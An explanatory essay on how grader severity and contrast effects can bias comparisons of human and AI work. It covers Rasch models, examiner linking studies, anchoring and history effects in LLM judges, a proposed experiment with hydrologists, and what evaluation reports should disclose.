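Here, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that grader's marks, while M and S are the average and standard deviation of all graders' marks together. If the hydrologist's marks average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and all graders' marks average 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, her mark of 7 becomes 7 + 1.5 × 1 = 8.5.

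This can create or erase differences when graders read different mixtures of work, as with the translation scores. Calculating μ and σ from only the linking answers avoids the problem.

The many-facet Rasch model makes better use of overlapping work. It estimates the quality of the answer, the difficulty of the task and the severity of the grader together. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, give a standard version:

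log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = Bₙ − Dᵢ − Cⱼ − Fₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that grader j gives person n a mark of k rather than k − 1 on task i. Bₙ is the person's ability, Dᵢ the task's difficulty, Cⱼ the grader's severity and Fₖ the difficulty of reaching mark k from k − 1.

For example, a specialist might have B = 1, with D = 0 for the task and F = 0.5 for the step from 7 to 8. With a grader whose C is 0, the logarithm of the odds is 0.5, so an 8 is more likely than a 7 by about 62 to 38. With a grader whose C is 1, it is −0.5, and a 7 is more likely by the same ratio. Once researchers have estimated C for both graders, they can calculate the score the specialist would have received from a grader of average severity. AI researchers have begun to use the model too. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to judgements of hateful comments, where a severe rater is one who needs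 more evidence before calling a comment hateful.

### Why one severity figure misses the shift

The standard model assigns each grader a single severity for the whole study. Suppose the hydrologist gives five human answers an 8 before she reads any AI output, then gives five equally good ones a 6 afterwards. A colleague gives all ten a 7. Both average 7, so the model treats them as equally severe and doesn't correct the hydrologist's 8s or 6s.

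The model also cannot detect a shift that all graders share. If every grader reads the AI answers first and then takes two points off every human answer, the model will attribute the low marks to poor human work.

Some newer models let a grader's severity vary over time. *Making Essay Test Scores Fairer With Statistics* (Braun and Wainer, 1989) had already described an adjustment for who read each essay and when, using the American Advanced Placement examinations. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) gives each grader a separate severity for each period and links it to the severity in the period before. This can detect the hydrologist's change between morning and afternoon, but it doesn't show whether AI output or tiredness caused it.

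Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add the effect of the previous item. In simplified form, the grader's severity becomes

Cⱼ + λⱼBₘ

where Bₘ is the quality of the item just before and λⱼ is how strongly grader j reacts to it. A positive λ means contrast and a negative one means assimilation. The model also lets graders become better or worse at telling good work from bad as they go on.

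This comes closest to what a study of AI output needs, but the order in which graders see the work must vary. If every human answer follows an AI answer, researchers can't statistically distinguish a contrast effect from worse human work. The model also accounts for only the previous item, whereas medical examiners seem to compare each candidate with an average of several recent ones.

### Adjusting examiners' marks with common videos

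Medical schools have tried linking in real examinations. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, used it at Keele, where eight separate groups of examiners assessed 113 students across twelve stations. The team filmed a few students at every station. Examiners marked their live students as usual and were also invited to score four videos from their own station, which about three-quarters agreed to do. Because different groups had scored the same performances, a many-facet Rasch model could estimate each group's severity and adjust the live students' marks.

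For students of the same ability, the harshest group would have given an average of 18.6 out of 27 and the most lenient 20.5. That difference is larger than the standard deviation of the students' ability (1.43). The average adjustment was 0.58 points and the largest was 1.03. Depending on the pass mark, the adjustment changed the result for 1 to 18 students.

A large adjustment can be inaccurate. A later study, *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, advised schools not to adjust real marks until simulations had tested the method. Yeates and McCray then ran simulations in which they knew every student's true performance. When examiners at two schools differed in severity by 20 percent of the scale, adjustment removed up to 71 percent of the error. When the schools did not differ, adjustment increased error by 2 percent under typical conditions, and by 22 percent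 when only half the examiners took part and scored just two videos each. A small set of linking scores contains a lot of chance variation, which the model can treat as a difference in severity.

Yeates and McCray suggest considering adjusted marks when groups differ by about 10 to 20 percent of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, that is at least one point, which may be as large as the gap between human and AI work. For smaller differences, they would keep the original marks and improve the examiners' training. They did not simulate contrast effects separately, so their results don't show how well linking would correct a shift in marks caused by work the examiner saw earlier.

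### Whether AI graders escape the problem

AI models now do much of this grading. According to Dev and colleagues, models given a single rubric sometimes matched or beat non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. Models don't get tired, but text that stays in their context (the material they process before answering) can influence their marks.

In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small LLaMA 2 model rated how relevant documents were to a search. They gave the same documents lower scores after highly relevant documents than after ones of low relevance. Earlier research had found this contrast effect in human assessors. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, tried to reduce it by telling models to imitate people with certain personalities. Imitating a very agreeable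 person reduced the effect in all eight test conditions for two Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5.

Earlier scores can also lower a model's marks. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered the average marks of seven of the eight models, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for the largest Llama model. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

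Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low prior scores, so they can't show whether a high one would raise marks. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The model may have marked down anything that seemed to have failed before, whatever the score. In another test, telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the prior score did not reduce the drop in marks, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger. The instruction to ignore it worked when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into categories, so teams would have to test it on their own task.

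*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured how a model's own earlier verdicts influence its later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether some code was ready for use, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 other questions with answers. The history changed a model's usual answer in about 15 percent of cases. Five earlier answers had as much influence as fifty, and the effect was about twice as large when the model had been unsure to begin with.

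Temkit concludes that models move towards the verdict they have mostly been giving, and that even a balanced history makes "no" more likely. The average shift was about five percentage points. But the paper's figures conflict with this conclusion. By Temkit's own definition of the measure, "no" became about 11 points less common after mostly negative histories. In a closer analysis of two of the models, "yes" also became more likely after every kind of history tested. The results are good evidence that a model's history affects its verdicts, but not of the direction of the effect.

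Unlike the hydrologist, an AI grader can mark each answer without seeing earlier work, if researchers start a fresh conversation every time and leave out earlier scores. Temkit recommends this, as do Kapetanovic and colleagues. This method does not correct a preference for longer answers, or a bias in the human marks that developers used to train or check the grader.

AI graders also vary in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale, and their average severity differed by up to 219 points. Switching to another version of a model changed marks by as much as 133 points. A team that updates its grader between marking the human answers and marking the AI answers could therefore create a gap larger than the one it wants to measure. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update detected four of the five shifts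 Sunkavalli studied. Marking each essay several times made the scores more consistent but not as accurate as human scores.

### An experiment that would test the claim

The search-relevance studies are a useful template because each model scored the same documents after seeing different earlier ones. But they compared only good and poor earlier documents, so they can't show which of the two changed the scores. A test with human experts needs more groups to separate the two effects.

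Researchers could recruit working hydrologists and randomly assign them to five groups. Four groups would first mark four answers to a question about nitrate in a farm well, and the fifth would mark nothing. Everyone would then mark the same six short human answers about the salty well, in random order. The first stage would use a different question so that graders don't learn about the road salt test from it.

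| Group | Answers marked first | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong AI answers, three pages each | The effect in question |
| 2 | Human answers of the same length and quality | Whether AI authorship or style matters |
| 3 | AI answers with the same points on half a page | Whether length matters |
| 4 | Ordinary human answers, half a page each | The normal standard after some marking |
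| 5 | None | Whether marking anything at all changes the standard |

The main comparison would be between groups 1 and 4. A separate panel should confirm beforehand that the answers for groups 1 to 3 are equally good. The graders should not know who wrote the answers or what the study is about. Some will guess, so the researchers should ask them at the end which answers they thought a machine had written. The researchers should also ask how often the graders read AI output at work, since regular readers may have changed their standards already.

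Each grader would give the answer a mark out of 10 and decide whether the well's owner could act on it. The second judgment helps to separate a harsher opinion from a different use of the scale. Graders would also choose the better answer in several pairs of human answers that differ in length and completeness. If group 1 chooses differently from group 4, its priorities have changed.

If the contrast effect is 0.6 standard deviations, as in the experiments with doctors, a study using one mark from each grader would need about 44 graders per group, or 220 hydrologists in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. An effect half as large would require about 175 per group, or 875 in all. Averaging each grader's six marks would reduce these numbers somewhat, but the later marks are harder to interpret because they follow other short answers. A team with less money could drop groups 3 and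 5 and still test the main claim.

Researchers should register the main comparison in advance, along with the smallest fall in grades that would matter. If the likely range of the result excludes a fall that large, the claim is wrong for graders and answers like those in the study. A result that merely misses statistical significance would not show that the claim is wrong.

### What reports should disclose

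*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to state whether grading was blinded, how they settled disagreements between graders and how closely the graders agreed. One of its model paragraphs includes random order as a way "to prevent order effects", but its grading criteria do not require developers to report the order. A developer could therefore meet the criteria without saying that every grader read the AI answers first.

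Reports that compare human and AI work should add a few facts:

- whether the same people graded both kinds of work, and in what order;
- what they read beforehand, including training examples and earlier AI output;
- how any repeated or linking answers scored, early and late and in each group;
- what human work scored when graders had not yet read the study's AI output;
- for AI graders, the exact version, whether each answer had a fresh context, and whether earlier scores were visible.

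Developers could publish each mark with an anonymous code for the grader, the answer's place in the grading order, and whether a human or an AI wrote it. They could withhold the answers themselves, which matters when the task concerns chemical or biological weapons. Other researchers could then check whether human work scored lower when graded just after AI output.
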